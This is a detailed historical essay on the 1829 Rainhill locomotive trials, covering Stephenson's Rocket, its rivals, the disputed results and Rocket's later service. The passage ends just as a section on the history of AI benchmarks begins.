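Timothy Burstall of Leith entered *Perseverance*, which used much the same machinery as a steam road coach he had helped to build. It never ran faster than six miles an hour at Rainhill. Burstall's son had visited the Newcastle factory on 31 August and looked over *Rocket* "with all the coolness imaginable" before anyone realised who he was. Stephenson was annoyed, but thought the Burstalls had too little time left to copy anything.

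*Cycloped*, built by Thomas Brandreth of Liverpool, was powered by two horses instead of a steam engine. The horses walked inside a frame at no more than a mile and a quarter an hour, and the mechanism converted this to five miles an hour with a load of five tons. Using Walker's figure for resistance, pulling that load took less than one horsepower. Pole wrote that the machine was generally admired but could not compete for the prize.

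### Sorting *Rocket*'s features

A general improvement raises an engine's performance in both tests and real use, while test-specific tuning raises the test result without a matching gain in use. A design change made to meet a rule can be either, because some rules at Rainhill reflected what the railway needed.

| Feature | Placing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 4 tons 5 cwt | Answer to the rules | It reduced the load and kept the engine 5 cwt below the four-wheel threshold |
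| Four wheels | Answer to the rules | A heavier engine would have needed six |
| Coke fuel | Answer to the rules | The railway's Act banned smoke, in service as well as in the contest |
| Last two boiler stays | Answer to the rules | Stephenson added them only so that the boiler could withstand the 150 lb test |
| One driven axle | Partly an answer to the rules | It saved weight and gave enough grip for the assigned load, but also avoided problems with coupling rods |
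| Many-tube boiler | General improvement | It made more steam from less fuel, whatever the load |
| Water-jacketed firebox | General improvement | It captured heat directly from the fire |
| Exhaust blast | General improvement | It made the fire burn harder when the engine needed more steam |
| Large wheels on thin axles | General improvement | They reduced rolling resistance |
| Spare cylinder power | Unclear | It could impress the judges with speed, or pull heavier trains in service |

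The single driven axle is the feature whose link to the contest rules is hardest to judge. Stephenson's estimates put the large wheels and their axle at 13¼ cwt and the small pair at 5 cwt. A second large pair in place of the small one would have added 8¼ cwt and taken the finished engine over the weight threshold, even before he added rods to connect the wheels. But he also had a reason unconnected with the contest. The iron tyres of an earlier engine were failing, and he blamed the coupling rods, which forced all the wheels to turn at the same rate even when wear had made them slightly different sizes. He thought this also wasted a good deal of power, and told Booth that the new engine would avoid the problem.

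### Whether Stephenson designed *Rocket* for the contest

Accounts that cite the historian J. B. Snell credit Stephenson with seeing what kind of engine the rules favoured. His letters to Booth show that he was working to the rules by August. He called *Rocket* the "premium" engine, after the prize. He planned to put 2½ tons on the driving wheels and warned that much less would leave the grip "inadequate to the load assigned". On 26 August he expected the engine to weigh about four tons, and he wrote that he was counting on a proportionally smaller load if it weighed less than four and a half.

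He also considered how the engine would look to the judges. On 31 August he told Booth that he was having it painted like a coach so that it would "look light which is one object we ought to aim at". The paint is the clearest case in the letters of tuning for the test, since it changed only the engine's appearance and not its weight.

Booth was the railway's treasurer as well as a partner in the entry, so Stephenson could ask him in advance whether the company would object to the weight on the driving wheels. Stephenson also kept his boiler tests to 120 lb at Booth's request, although the rules allowed the company to test up to 150 lb.

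These letters all date from after the prize was announced, but much of the thinking behind *Rocket* was older. On 31 January 1828, nearly fifteen months before the directors offered the prize, George Stephenson wrote to his son about an earlier engine for Liverpool. In the letter, which Pole reprinted, George said the engine "ought to be made light, as it is intended to run fast". He and Booth also wanted its chimneys to be no more than fifteen feet high, the limit later set in the April stipulations. At least in this case, the rule may have followed the Stephensons' plans for the line.

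The boiler came out of a long series of experiments. Pole described engines with water inside small tubes, which clogged and burned out, and others with two flues or a flue that doubled back. In 1828 the Stephensons tried a boiler with small bent tubes branching from the main flue, which also failed. A coke-burning boiler succeeded late that year. Bailey counts *Rocket* among a series of prototypes that Robert designed between 1828 and 1830, and writes that he was already designing it when the railway announced the trials. Pole writes that he began it after the announcement. In both accounts, Robert was trying to make more steam well before the railway offered a prize.

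The number of wheels is better evidence that the contest changed the design. In November 1828 George had told the directors that engines on six wheels would put a third less weight on the rails at each wheel and would cross the soft ground of Chat Moss more easily. Five months later the rules allowed a sufficiently light engine to run on four, and Robert built one. George may have had heavier engines in mind, so this doesn't prove that Robert would otherwise have used six wheels. But neither George's 1828 letter nor Bailey's account gives a target weight for *Rocket* from before the contest, and Robert tied the weight directly to the load in his letters. The rules probably determined *Rocket*'s size and number of wheels, while the boiler came from work the Stephensons needed for an engine of any size.

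## The trials of October 1829

The trials ran from 6 to 14 October on a level stretch of the line at Rainhill, about ten miles from Liverpool. Rastrick noted weights, times and fuel as the judges measured them. Stephenson and Locke described the trials day by day in their reply to Walker, which Stephenson and colleagues reprinted. Stephenson had won the prize by then, but his figures for the two longest runs closely match Rastrick's.

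### The first two days

The Sheffield and Rotherham Independent estimated that 10,000 or more people attended on Tuesday 6 October. Nearly 200 railway labourers, acting as special constables, could not keep people off the track. The directors rode in from Huyton behind one of Stephenson's locomotives, which pulled them up one of the two slopes where Walker had wanted fixed engines.

*Rocket* ran first. The judges had not yet weighed it, so they used a stated weight of 4 tons 3 cwt and set a load of 12 tons 9 cwt, slightly less than the load Stephenson and Locke later reported. *Pages 20 and 21 of the Notebook of John Urpeth Rastrick* gives Rastrick's time for four trips, totalling about 13½ miles, as 67 minutes 20 seconds, or 12 miles an hour. Rastrick then subtracted 7 minutes 20 seconds for reversing at the ends of the course, which raised the average to 13½ miles an hour.

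*Novelty* ran without a train because the judges and its builders had not decided what it should pull. The *Mechanics' Magazine* reported its speed as 28 miles an hour (reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *The Novelty*). *Sans Pareil* also appeared, but nobody measured its performance.

On 7 October *Novelty* ran with its load, but its bellows broke before it finished a second trip. *Sans Pareil* had a boiler fault, and the judges gave Hackworth more time to repair it. *Rocket* instead pulled spectators in a coach for thirty people, at 24 to 30 miles an hour. That evening the judges told Stephenson to have *Rocket* ready at eight the next morning for its official test.

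### *Rocket*'s official run

*Rocket* weighed 4 tons 5 cwt, and its assigned load of 12 tons 15 cwt consisted of the tender and two carriages loaded with stones. The fire took 57 minutes to raise steam to 50 lb per square inch.

*Rocket* set off at about 10.37 in the morning. It did not turn round at the ends of the course, so it pulled its carriages eastward and pushed them westward. The first 35 miles took 3 hours 11 minutes 48 seconds, including 2 hours 14 minutes 8 seconds for the 30 miles at full speed. After a stop of 14 minutes 34 seconds for coke and water, the second 35 miles took 2 hours 57 minutes 9 seconds, with 2 hours 6 minutes 49 seconds at full speed. It finished at five in the afternoon.

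Rocket ran fastest at the end of each journey, averaging more than 19 miles an hour over the last three miles at full speed. Stephenson and Locke took this as evidence that the engine had been working well within its power.

In *Pages 28 and 29 of the Notebook of John Urpeth Rastrick*, Rastrick calculated *Rocket*'s coke consumption from the weight of each sack. The engine had burned 1,127 lb, and he subtracted 42 lb for the stop between journeys, which left 1,085 lb for 70 miles, or 15.5 lb a mile. He assumed that the fire burned as fast during the stop as on the move. It probably burned more slowly without the exhaust blast to draw air through it, but the whole deduction is less than 4 per cent of the coke burned.

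Stephenson and Locke calculated the fuel used per ton for both the whole train and the useful load. Rastrick also excluded the weight of the carriages and got 2.31 lb a mile for each ton of goods, but he used the 6.7 tons of goods from the practice run two days earlier.

### Why accounts give different speeds

The same run produces averages from 11 to nearly 16 miles an hour.

| What the average covers | Distance | Time | Miles an hour |
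|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the stop for coke and water | 70 miles | 6 h 23 min 31 s | 11.0 |
| Both journeys, including the ends of the course | 70 miles | 6 h 8 min 57 s | 11.4 |
| Full-speed stretches, first journey | 30 miles | 2 h 14 min 8 s | 13.4 |
| Full-speed stretches, second journey | 30 miles | 2 h 6 min 49 s | 14.2 |
| Eastward full-speed stretches, second journey | 15 miles | 57 min 12 s | 15.7 |

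Most of the difference comes from the ends of the course, where the engine had to stop forty times in the day. Slowing down and starting again took up ten miles and 1 hour 48 minutes, an average of less than 6 miles an hour. A train running straight through from Liverpool to Manchester would have lost far less time. *Rocket* averaged more than the required ten miles an hour whether or not this time counted.

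Stephenson and Locke preferred the last figure in the table, which was also the most flattering average for them. They argued, reasonably, that pushing a train caused more friction than pulling it, and that a working engine would normally pull.

Many modern summaries give *Rocket*'s speed as 12 miles an hour, which is close to its average for the second journey when the ends of the course are included. The top speeds of 30 miles an hour or more come from runs without the assigned load. With its load, *Rocket* was fastest on the last eastward stretch, at 24 miles an hour.

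### *Novelty* on 10 October

No engine ran on 9 October. The judges had planned a longer break, but Braithwaite and Ericsson asked to run on Saturday the 10th. According to an advertisement, *Novelty* would do more work than any other engine there. Its useful load was 6 tons 17 cwt.

*Novelty* started at eleven and passed the first post. On the way back, the pipe carrying water from its feed pump to the boiler burst, ending the test. *Novelty* had averaged more than 15 miles an hour, but over too short a distance to judge its power or fuel use.

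The builders repaired the pipe the same day. *Novelty* then ran again with a load, and the *Independent* reported just over 17 miles an hour on one stretch and an average of 13 over two trips, including stops. *Rocket* also ran that day, covering seven miles in 14 minutes. The judges agreed to test *Sans Pareil* on Tuesday the 13th and to give *Novelty* another attempt on the 14th.

### *Sans Pareil* on 13 October

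*Sans Pareil* weighed 4 tons 15½ cwt, which was over the limit for an engine on four wheels, and the judges considered it ineligible. Hackworth replied that the weighing machine was wrong. Rastrick noted that all the engine's wheels had stood on the plate together, whereas he had recorded *Rocket*'s two axles separately. The different methods could give slightly different results, but the scales would have had to read about 6 per cent too high for *Sans Pareil* to be within the limit.

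The judges decided to let Sans Pareil run under the same conditions as the other engines, to see whether its performance justified an exception. It pulled its assigned load of 14 tons 6½ cwt steadily for more than two hours. Then, on the return leg of its eighth trip, the feed pump failed and the water in the boiler fell too low. This melted a lead plug, fitted to protect the boiler, and steam and water escaped. The engine had covered 27½ miles, half a mile short of eight full trips, and burned 1,269 lb of coke.

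Rastrick recorded the engine's return at 12.55. Hackworth's men replaced the plug, relit the fire and had steam up again by 2.15, but the pump failed a second time and they gave up. Stephenson and Locke wrote only that it had become too late to continue.

| | *Rocket* | *Sans Pareil* |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and assigned load | 17 tons | 19 tons 2 cwt |
| Distance run | 70 miles | 27½ miles |
| Average speed, full-speed stretches | 13.8 mph | 13.9 mph |
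| Average speed, ends included | 11.4 mph | 11.5 mph |
| Coke burned | 1,085 lb | 1,269 lb |
| Coke per ton-mile, whole train | 0.91 lb | 2.4 lb |
| Coke per ton-mile, useful load | 1.63 lb | 4.2 lb |
| Water used | 579 gallons | 274 gallons |
| Coke per gallon of water | 1.9 lb | 4.6 lb |

*Sans Pareil* matched *Rocket*'s speed with a train about an eighth heavier, but it burned over two and a half times as much coke per ton per mile. At that rate, it would have burned about 1,615 lb in 35 miles, one and a half times what *Rocket* burned in 70 miles.

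Almost all of the difference came from how the engines made steam. *Sans Pareil* took only about 7 per cent more water from its tender per ton-mile, but needed nearly two and a half times as much coke to boil each gallon. Wood blamed the single flue, which let much of the heat escape, and the fierce blast, which threw out unburned coke.

### The last day and the award

On 14 October *Novelty* completed its first trip at 10¾ miles an hour. During the second, the flue inside its horizontal boiler collapsed and steam rushed into the fire. The judges blamed a newly made joint that had not yet hardened. Stephenson and Locke examined the flue afterwards and thought its collapse was enough to explain the accident. Wood thought either cause was possible, but he blamed the engine's construction and saw no fault in its principle. Braithwaite and Ericsson withdrew the engine and later lowered the flue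 to prevent another failure of this kind.

Hackworth then asked for a second run. The judges refused because *Sans Pareil* was overweight and because they could not recommend an engine of its type to the directors.

*Perseverance* had been damaged on its way to Rainhill and ran for the first time that day. It was too slow to qualify, and Burstall said he did not intend to compete. He received a consolation payment of £25. Stephenson and Locke believed that Brandreth had also withdrawn *Cycloped*.

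*Rocket* had met every condition and won the £500 prize. Stephenson ran it without a train for two trips, at 35 miles an hour, to show how much power it had in reserve.

### What decided the result

*Rocket*, *Sans Pareil* and *Novelty* all exceeded ten miles an hour with their assigned loads, and *Rocket* and *Sans Pareil* ran at almost the same speed. Only *Sans Pareil* broke the weight rule, and the judges let it run anyway. The engines differed mainly in endurance. In their official tests, *Rocket* completed twenty trips, *Sans Pareil* nearly eight and *Novelty* one.

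Builders knew from the April stipulations that an engine had to be reliable and meet the limits on weight, load and speed. But the judges announced the 70-mile run only on 7 October, too late for anyone to design an engine around it. Rastrick wrote a month later that he had thought the judges had no power to change the load, so they had devised the best test they could with the load as it stood.

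Completing the distance also depended on preparation. Stephenson had a locomotive factory and had tried *Rocket* at Killingworth a month earlier. Hackworth had no factory of his own and relied on several firms for parts, according to Spartacus Educational's article *Sans Pareil*. Braithwaite and Ericsson reportedly had only seven weeks to design and build *Novelty*. Several of the failures were in pumps, pipes and bellows, and more testing might have prevented them. The collapse of *Novelty*'s flue is stronger evidence of a weak design than those failures are.

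*Rocket* would probably have won even if *Sans Pareil* had finished, because the prize was for the most improved engine and *Sans Pareil* was overweight and burned far more fuel. The judges would have had a harder choice if *Novelty* had finished, because nobody had reliably measured its fuel use.

Stephenson and Locke did not think the contest had shown what locomotives could do. They admitted that, apart from the speeds, no result at Rainhill was clearly better than the daily work of other engines then in use, and they blamed the small loads for this.

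### Complaints of unfairness

The winning side had close ties to the company through George Stephenson and Booth. IET's *How a father and son kept the industrial revolution on the rails* notes that Wood, one of the judges, was also a close associate of George Stephenson.

Hackworth's friends suspected that the contest was unfair. In *Letter from William Kitching, Darlington to Timothy Hackworth*, Kitching wrote on 17 October that, from what he had heard, Booth's engine was to win "without either Judge or Jury". He was in Darlington and repeating hearsay, so the letter is better evidence that Hackworth's friends were suspicious than that the trials were unfair.

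Hackworth, who was competing against George Stephenson, openly accused Stephenson's people of conspiring to hinder him, according to a letter of 16 October by John Dixon, who sided with Stephenson. Dixon wrote that Hackworth had been bad-tempered since he arrived, and that nothing "our men" did for him was right.

The most specific complaint concerned *Sans Pareil*'s cylinders, which Robert Stephenson's firm had cast. Hackworth wrote that month that the engine had failed because of a defective casting. According to WordDisk's *Sans Pareil*, the cylinder wall should have been 1¾ inches thick but was ⅝ of an inch where it broke. The same article argues against sabotage, on the grounds that Hackworth had ordered more than twenty castings and chosen the best two. The casting may well have been bad, but Rastrick's notes as a judge attribute the stop to the pump and the plug and don't mention a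 broken cylinder.

The judges' refusal to give *Sans Pareil* a second run is harder to assess. *Novelty* had made three attempts with its load, and *Sans Pareil* only one. The judges had also let Hackworth run to see whether his engine deserved an exception to the weight rule, and it had shown good speed before a minor part failed. But *Novelty* had not broken that rule, and the judges had already given Hackworth nearly a week for repairs and seen how much coke his engine burned.

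The judges gave *Novelty* repeated chances and a generous load, which is evidence against a plan to favour *Rocket*. Rastrick, one of the judges, also built locomotives, and according to the museum's entry for *The Rastrick Notebook*, *Rocket* made his own engine *Agenoria* out of date. The judges had little choice over the award, because only *Rocket* had done what they asked. In *Letter, Timothy Hackworth to the L&MR Board, 1829*, Hackworth accepted that *Sans Pareil* had failed the judges' task and asked the directors to consider the good results of later tests.

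### The 2002 restaging

In 2002 the BBC restaged the contest on the Llangollen Railway in Wales for a television programme. According to the Science Museum Group's *Digital Betacam of rushes for BBC's Timewatch* (2002), the replicas of *Rocket* and *Sans Pareil* came from the group's collection, and *Novelty* from the Swedish Railway Museum. *Rocket* won again, while *Sans Pareil* completed 11 of the 20 runs and *Novelty* 10. *Novelty* nearly matched *Rocket* in fuel efficiency, but melted ash gradually blocked the air to its fire. The original *Novelty* had never run long enough for this problem to appear.

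The result weakly supports the view that *Rocket* was the most reliable of the three designs. Engineers had altered the replicas to meet modern safety rules and to deal with problems found in use. The materials, fuel and crews' experience also differed from those of 1829, and the organisers had to adjust for these differences before they could compare speed and fuel use. The replicas could not reproduce the hurried workmanship that caused some of the original breakdowns, and they had faults of their own.

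An anniversary event in May 1980 had gone very differently. According to an enthusiast's account, Six Bells Junction's *24th May 1980*, the *Rocket* replica derailed three times before the parade and *Novelty* could not raise enough steam. *Sans Pareil* needed a tow on the way out but returned under its own power.

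## From contest engine to working engine, 1829 to 1840

Robert Stephenson won the prize at Rainhill and then criticised the test. In February 1830 he and Joseph Locke wrote a reply to Walker, which is reprinted by Stephenson and colleagues. Stephenson and Locke argued that the assigned loads were too small and blamed Walker and Rastrick's report for them. They also gave results from runs with heavier trains.

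### Coke and the weight of the train

In its official test, *Rocket* burned 0.91 lb of coke per ton-mile for the whole train, or 1.63 lb per useful ton-mile, which counts only the wagons and their contents. Stephenson and Locke's lower figure of 1.13 lb per useful ton-mile was for a train of 37¼ tons instead of 17. Wagons and goods would have made up 30 tons of that train, and the engine a ninth of its weight instead of a quarter.

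They also reported two long runs by newer engines, which differed from *Rocket* only in having more and narrower tubes. One took a load of 34½ tons over 43½ miles and burned 1,422 lb of coke. That is 0.95 lb per useful ton-mile, or 0.79 lb if the engine and tender are counted in the load. The other pulled a lighter train, mostly of about 26 tons, and burned even less coke per ton-mile: 0.83 lb by the first measure and 0.67 lb by the second.

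About four-fifths of the fall from 1.63 lb to 0.95 lb of coke per useful ton-mile came from the heavier load, which spread the weight of the engine and tender over more goods. If the first of these engines had burned coke at *Rocket*'s rate of 0.91 lb per ton-mile of the whole train, it would have used 1.09 lb per useful ton-mile. The narrower tubes may explain the rest of the fall, but *Rocket* had also stopped forty times in its official test, and each restart used extra fuel.

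### What *Rocket* could pull

Rastrick estimated that *Rocket* had 10 to 12 horsepower, about twice what the trial required, and should have been able to pull six times its own weight instead of three.

On 19 October, five days after the trials ended, Stephenson and Locke tried heavier loads on a level stretch a mile and a half long. *Rocket* pulled 30 tons plus its tender, a total of 37¼ tons including the engine, and covered nine miles in six runs at an average of 13 miles an hour. It then went slightly faster with a train of about 41 tons, which Stephenson and Locke attributed to steam that had built up while men coupled the extra wagons.

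That explanation shows a weakness in the test, since an engine can run a mile and a half partly on stored steam. Another run is better evidence of how fast the boiler could make steam. With a load of 34½ tons, *Rocket* started with so little steam that it could barely move. It averaged five or six miles an hour over the first quarter-mile and was doing more than twelve by the end. The crew added no fuel and adjusted nothing, yet the boiler held more steam at the finish than at the start, so the fire was making steam faster than the cylinders used it.

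Whether these runs exceeded Rastrick's estimate depends on the resistance of the wagons. Moving 37¼ tons at 13 miles an hour takes 16 horsepower at Walker's 12.44 lb a ton. It takes 11 horsepower, which is within Rastrick's range, at the 8.63 lb he estimated for *Rocket*.

A steep hill gives a better measure of power because most of the resistance comes from gravity. Stephenson and Locke took *Rocket* up one of the 1 in 96 slopes at Rainhill with a train of 20 tons 12 cwt, engine included. It climbed the mile and a half in 7 minutes 10 seconds, at 12½ miles an hour. This took between 22 and 25 horsepower, depending on which figure for wagon resistance is right. The boiler may not have been able to keep that up for long. Still, *Rocket* had pulled more than 16 tons up the slope, when the judges had given it only 12¾ tons on the level. Walker had thought an engine twice its weight could barely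 take its own tender up that slope.

The climb also required a grip of about a ninth of the weight on the driving wheels, twice what Booth allowed for rails at their worst. Stephenson and Locke wrote that the rails were, if anything, worse than usual that day. If so, a single driven axle was enough for light trains on the hills in ordinary conditions, though not on very slippery rails.

In *Railway Machinery*, the engineer Daniel Kinnear Clark compared older engines by multiplying the weight of the whole train by its speed on level track. The same calculation for *Rocket* shows how little the contest required of it.

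| Engine | Engine weight | Whole train | Speed | Tons × miles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killingworth colliery engine, before 1829 | over 6 tons | 50 tons | 6 mph | 300 |
| Walker's model engine | 8 tons | 30 tons | 10 mph | 300 |
| *Rocket*, official test | 4¼ tons | 17 tons | 13.8 mph | 235 |
| *Rocket*, 19 October | 4¼ tons | 37¼ tons | 13 mph | 484 |

By this measure, *Rocket* did less work in its official test than an old colliery engine could. Eleven days later it did twice as much, with a heavier train. The winners ran the later tests themselves, without judges, so the exact figures are best treated with some caution. But the two long runs with the newer engines make it hard to doubt that *Rocket* could pull far more than its assigned load.

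The railway was planned for heavier trains than those at Rainhill. In their cost estimate, Stephenson and Locke assumed that each engine would take 20 tons of goods and travel 90 miles a day. At that rate, the expected traffic would need 67 engines at work, plus ten to help on the slopes. *Rocket*'s official load contained roughly 6½ tons of goods, and the railway would have needed more than 200 engines with trains of that size.

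Their estimate used the calculated pull of a working engine with two cylinders 10 inches across, which gave the steam over 50% more area to push on than *Rocket*'s 8-inch cylinders. Four months after the contest, its winner was already basing his plans for the railway on a stronger engine.

Stephenson and Locke also warned that an engine could not trade speed for load without limit. *Rocket* would not pull three times as much at four miles an hour, they wrote, because they had built it to run at about twelve. They added that an engine that hauled earth wagons near Liverpool at about six miles an hour could not keep up twenty even without a train. An engine works best within a certain range of piston speeds, so a railway with both fast passenger trains and heavy goods trains would do better with two kinds of engine.

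### The engines that followed

The company bought several more engines of *Rocket*'s type before the line opened in September 1830. Stephenson's firm then changed the design quickly.

| Engine | Built | Cylinders | Driven wheels | Work in service or on trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rocket* | 1829 | 8 in, outside, at the rear, steeply sloped | 2 of 4 | 37¼ tons, engine included, at 13 mph |
| *Arrow*, *Comet*, *Dart* and others | 1830 | outside, at the rear | 2 of 4 | an engine of this type took 34½ tons over 43½ miles |
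| *Northumbrian* | 1830 | outside, at the rear, nearly level | 2 of 4 | led the opening procession |
| *Planet* | 1830 | 11 in, inside, at the front, level | 2 of 4 | Liverpool to Manchester in an hour |
| *Samson* | 1831 | 14 in, inside, at the front | 4 of 4 | 18 loaded carriages |
| *Patentee* | 1834 | inside, at the front | 2 of 6 | model for the firm's standard passenger engine |

*Northumbrian* reached the railway at the end of July 1830. Its firebox was part of the boiler instead of a separate box joined to it by pipes. At the other end of the boiler was a smokebox, a chamber below the chimney where ash could collect. Its cylinders lay almost level, so their thrust no longer pushed the engine up and down on its springs, and it ran more smoothly.

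It also broke three of the limits in the April stipulations. It weighed more than seven tons, when the maximum was six. It had four wheels, which the rules allowed only for engines of up to four and a half tons. And it cost £700, which was £150 more than the directors' maximum price. The company was buying it less than ten months after the trials, although the contest rules would have excluded it.

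*Northumbrian* led the procession when the line opened, running on the railway's first rails, so the company did not need stronger track to use heavier engines. The six-ton limit may still have had a purpose, because a heavy engine could wear out the rails sooner.

Most of *Northumbrian*'s extra weight rested on the small, undriven rear wheels, so the driving wheels had too little grip for so heavy an engine. *Planet*, which followed that autumn, reversed the layout. Stephenson put the cylinders at the front, between the wheels, and drove the rear axle, close to the heavy firebox. He also added a dome on top of the boiler to collect steam well above the water, which kept water out of the cylinders. On 23 November 1830 *Planet* ran the thirty miles from Liverpool to Manchester in an hour.

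At a given steam pressure, an engine's pulling force increases with piston area and stroke length and decreases with the size of its driving wheels. By this calculation, *Planet*, with 11-inch cylinders, a 16-inch stroke and five-foot wheels, could pull 1.7 times as hard as *Rocket*.

*Samson* was built for goods. *Pages 90 and 91 of the Notebook of John Urpeth Rastrick*, from August 1833, lists it among the "luggage" engines, with 14-inch cylinders, wheels of four and a half feet and a train of 18 loaded carriages. If its stroke was the same as *Planet*'s, it could pull about three times as hard as *Rocket*. Rods joined all four wheels, so the engine's whole weight helped it grip the rails. But it was slower, because each mile took about three times as much steam as *Rocket* needed at the same pressure, and the boiler could make steam only so fast.

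*Patentee* was an enlarged *Planet* with a third axle behind the firebox. The extra wheels steadied the engine and allowed a bigger fire. The railway began adding a third axle to engines it already owned, starting with *Mercury* in 1833, and every new engine it acquired from 1836 had six wheels. George Stephenson had recommended six wheels to the directors in 1828, before the contest rules made four attractive. But his son's firm also put *Planet* and *Samson* on four wheels when no contest encouraged it, so the rules can't be the only reason *Rocket* had four.

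### Why large engines paid for goods

In September 1833 the civil engineer John Dixon reported on the speed and fuel consumption of the railway's locomotives in *Observations on Locomotive Engines and Their Performances*. He concluded that the larger engines, though slower and heavier, were the most profitable for hauling freight. In their 1829 notice, the directors had preferred a lighter machine that could pull its proportionate load.

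Stephenson and Locke's cost estimate suggests why large engines paid. They put the yearly cost of a working engine at £324 12s 10d, including £80 12s for the driver and his assistant. A larger engine needed the same two men, so if it pulled twice as much, the wages per ton fell by half.

The load ratio did not measure this advantage. At Rainhill, a large engine and a small one passed the same test if each pulled three times its weight, but on the railway, using one large engine to do the work of two small ones saved a crew. For goods trains, the directors would have learned more from the cost of moving a ton than from the load ratio. For passenger trains, however, the company kept buying fast engines with one driven axle.

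### What became of the entries

*Rocket* took part in the opening procession on 15 September 1830, when it struck and killed William Huskisson, a Member of Parliament for Liverpool. Within a few years the company had rebuilt it to resemble *Northumbrian*, with a smokebox, a larger firebox and cylinders set nearly level. The changes were so extensive that *The Engineer* magazine argued in about 1884 that the *Rocket* of 1829 and the *Rocket* of 1830 were different engines.

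Historians know little about Rocket's daily work on the line, which lasted until about 1834. In October 1834 it was used to test a rotary steam engine designed by Lord Dundonald. Mechanics removed the cylinders and mounted two of his engines on the driving axle, at a cost of nearly £80. According to one witness, the modified locomotive could not pull a train of empty carriages.

In April 1837 the company sold *Rocket* for £300 to Lord Carlisle's mineral railway near Brampton in Cumberland. It proved too light for the trains there, and the railway stopped using it in 1840. It went to the Patent Office Museum in London in 1862.

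*Sans Pareil* had a longer working life than *Rocket*, although the judges would not recommend it to the directors. The Liverpool and Manchester company bought it after the trials and leased it in 1831 to the Bolton and Leigh Railway, where it ran until 1844, four years after *Rocket* stopped running. A colliery at Coppull then used it as a stationary boiler until 1863.

*Novelty* improved greatly once its builders had time to work on it. They gave the bellows their own cylinder, lowered the flue and made a better connection between the two parts of the boiler. On 26 January 1830 it pulled about 28 tons for some 30 miles. Rastrick, in *Pages 72 and 73 of the Notebook of John Urpeth Rastrick*, copied out an account of this run written by Robert Daglish, an engineer from near Wigan. *Novelty* used 588 lb of coke, including 62 lb to raise steam.

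That is 0.61 lb per useful ton-mile, well below the 0.83 and 0.95 lb of Stephenson's newer engines. The result supports Wood's earlier view that *Novelty*'s method might, in theory, save fuel. However, the run averaged only 8 miles an hour, two less than the Rainhill minimum, so the comparison overstates the saving.

By August 1833 Daglish's son had rebuilt *Novelty* for a railway at St Helens. Rastrick recorded that it now had 58 brass tubes, each 1⅜ inches across. Their combined circumference was about 250 inches, slightly more than that of *Rocket*'s 25 tubes. The rebuilt engine pulled twelve empty wagons, weighing 24 tons, up a slope of 1 in 330 at 15 miles an hour. At Rainhill it had pulled a useful load of less than 7 tons on level track. The rebuild gave a rival engine the central feature of *Rocket*'s boiler when there was no contest to win, which is good evidence that the tubes were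 a general improvement.

### Misfit or ordinary progress

*Rocket*'s short career on the line has two main explanations. The contest may have led Stephenson to build an engine too small for the railway's trains, or locomotives may have been improving so fast that any engine of 1829 would soon have been out of date.

If the contest caused *Rocket*'s quick obsolescence, later engines should differ from it mainly in the things the rules restricted, and engines built without those restrictions should have lasted longer. If ordinary progress was the cause, later engines should also differ in ways unrelated to the rules, and should have become obsolete about as quickly as *Rocket* did.

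The argument that *Rocket* was poorly suited to regular railway work rests on its weight and grip. *Northumbrian* was much heavier, *Samson* drove all four wheels, and *Rocket* was too light for the mineral trains at Brampton. *Sans Pareil*, which Hackworth designed for the same contest, had over 80 per cent more weight on its driven wheels than *Rocket* and worked on another railway for thirteen years. The two lines may have had different traffic, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that a single driven axle, which suited the light loads at Rainhill, was a handicap in heavy work.

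The engines of early 1830 count against this explanation. Stephenson and Locke reported that one of them weighed about 7 tons with its tender, slightly less than *Rocket* with its own. The contest was over, and the company could have ordered something bigger. The company and the builder seem to have still thought an engine of *Rocket*'s size would do, though they may have been copying a proven winner while they waited for a better design.

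No rule discouraged later changes such as level cylinders, a smokebox or a steam dome, and the company added the first two to *Rocket* itself. *Northumbrian*, which was not bound by the rules, did not have a long career either. The company offered it to the London and Birmingham Railway for £450 in 1836, a year before selling *Rocket*, but the London and Birmingham declined. Only ten of the company's first 32 engines were left by 1840, and *Planet* went in that year or the next. *Rocket*'s career was short by later standards but not unusual for an engine of its generation.

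People also wanted light engines before the contest. Clark traced the need for light, powerful engines to a taste for speed that followed the opening of the Stockton and Darlington Railway in 1825. George Stephenson supports this in a letter of January 1828, where he wanted an engine to be light because it was to run fast.

The two explanations are hard to separate because much of the progress came from building larger engines. Grace's Guide reports that the Killingworth engines of 1829 could evaporate 16 cubic feet of water an hour. *Rocket* evaporated 18¼ at Rainhill, and a Stephenson engine of 1849 evaporated 77, more than four times as much as *Rocket*.

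Better use of fuel accounts for only a small part of that increase. Edward Woods, in *Observations on the Consumption of Fuel and the Evaporation of Water*, found from many experiments on the railway's engines that a pound of coke turned more than 8 lb of boiling water into steam. *Rocket*'s figure at Rainhill, adjusted for its cold starting water, was about 6 lb. Fuel economy had improved by roughly a third, so to make four times as much steam, the later engines must also have burned about three times as much coke an hour, which took bigger fires and boilers.

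The French engineer François de Pambour, who studied the line in 1834, offered another reason for the early retirements. He judged a third of the railway's thirty or so engines useless, mostly the oldest, and wrote that they were "out of proportion with the work required of them". He blamed the company's inexperience when it ordered them, not the contest. On this view *Rocket* was too small, but the rules only reflected a mistake the company would probably have made anyway, because nobody in 1829 knew how heavy its trains would be.

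Pambour also reported that when an engine needed serious repairs, the workshop took it apart and built what was really a new engine, reusing any sound pieces and keeping the old name. An engine could therefore seem to last for years when little of the original was left, which makes engines' working lives difficult to compare.

Records of individual trains between 1830 and 1834 could help settle the matter. They would suggest misfit if the railway took *Rocket* off trains that *Northumbrian* could manage and kept the heavier engines of 1830 at work for years after the light ones, and ordinary progress if light and heavy engines of the same age left service together. The sale dates of *Rocket* and *Northumbrian* fit the second pattern, but cover only two engines. The contest probably helps explain why heavier engines replaced *Rocket* on the main work within a year. It is less likely to have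 made much difference to how long the railway kept *Rocket*, since engines built without the rules were soon obsolete too.

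## How AI research came to compete on shared tests, 1986 to 2024

The Liverpool and Manchester directors ran their contest once, over nine days. AI researchers use the same tests for years, and thousands of teams may measure their systems on one of them. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples, called the training data, rather than following rules that researchers wrote for the task. The result is called a model. Researchers then need to know how well it handles examples that were not in the training data.

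### The common task method

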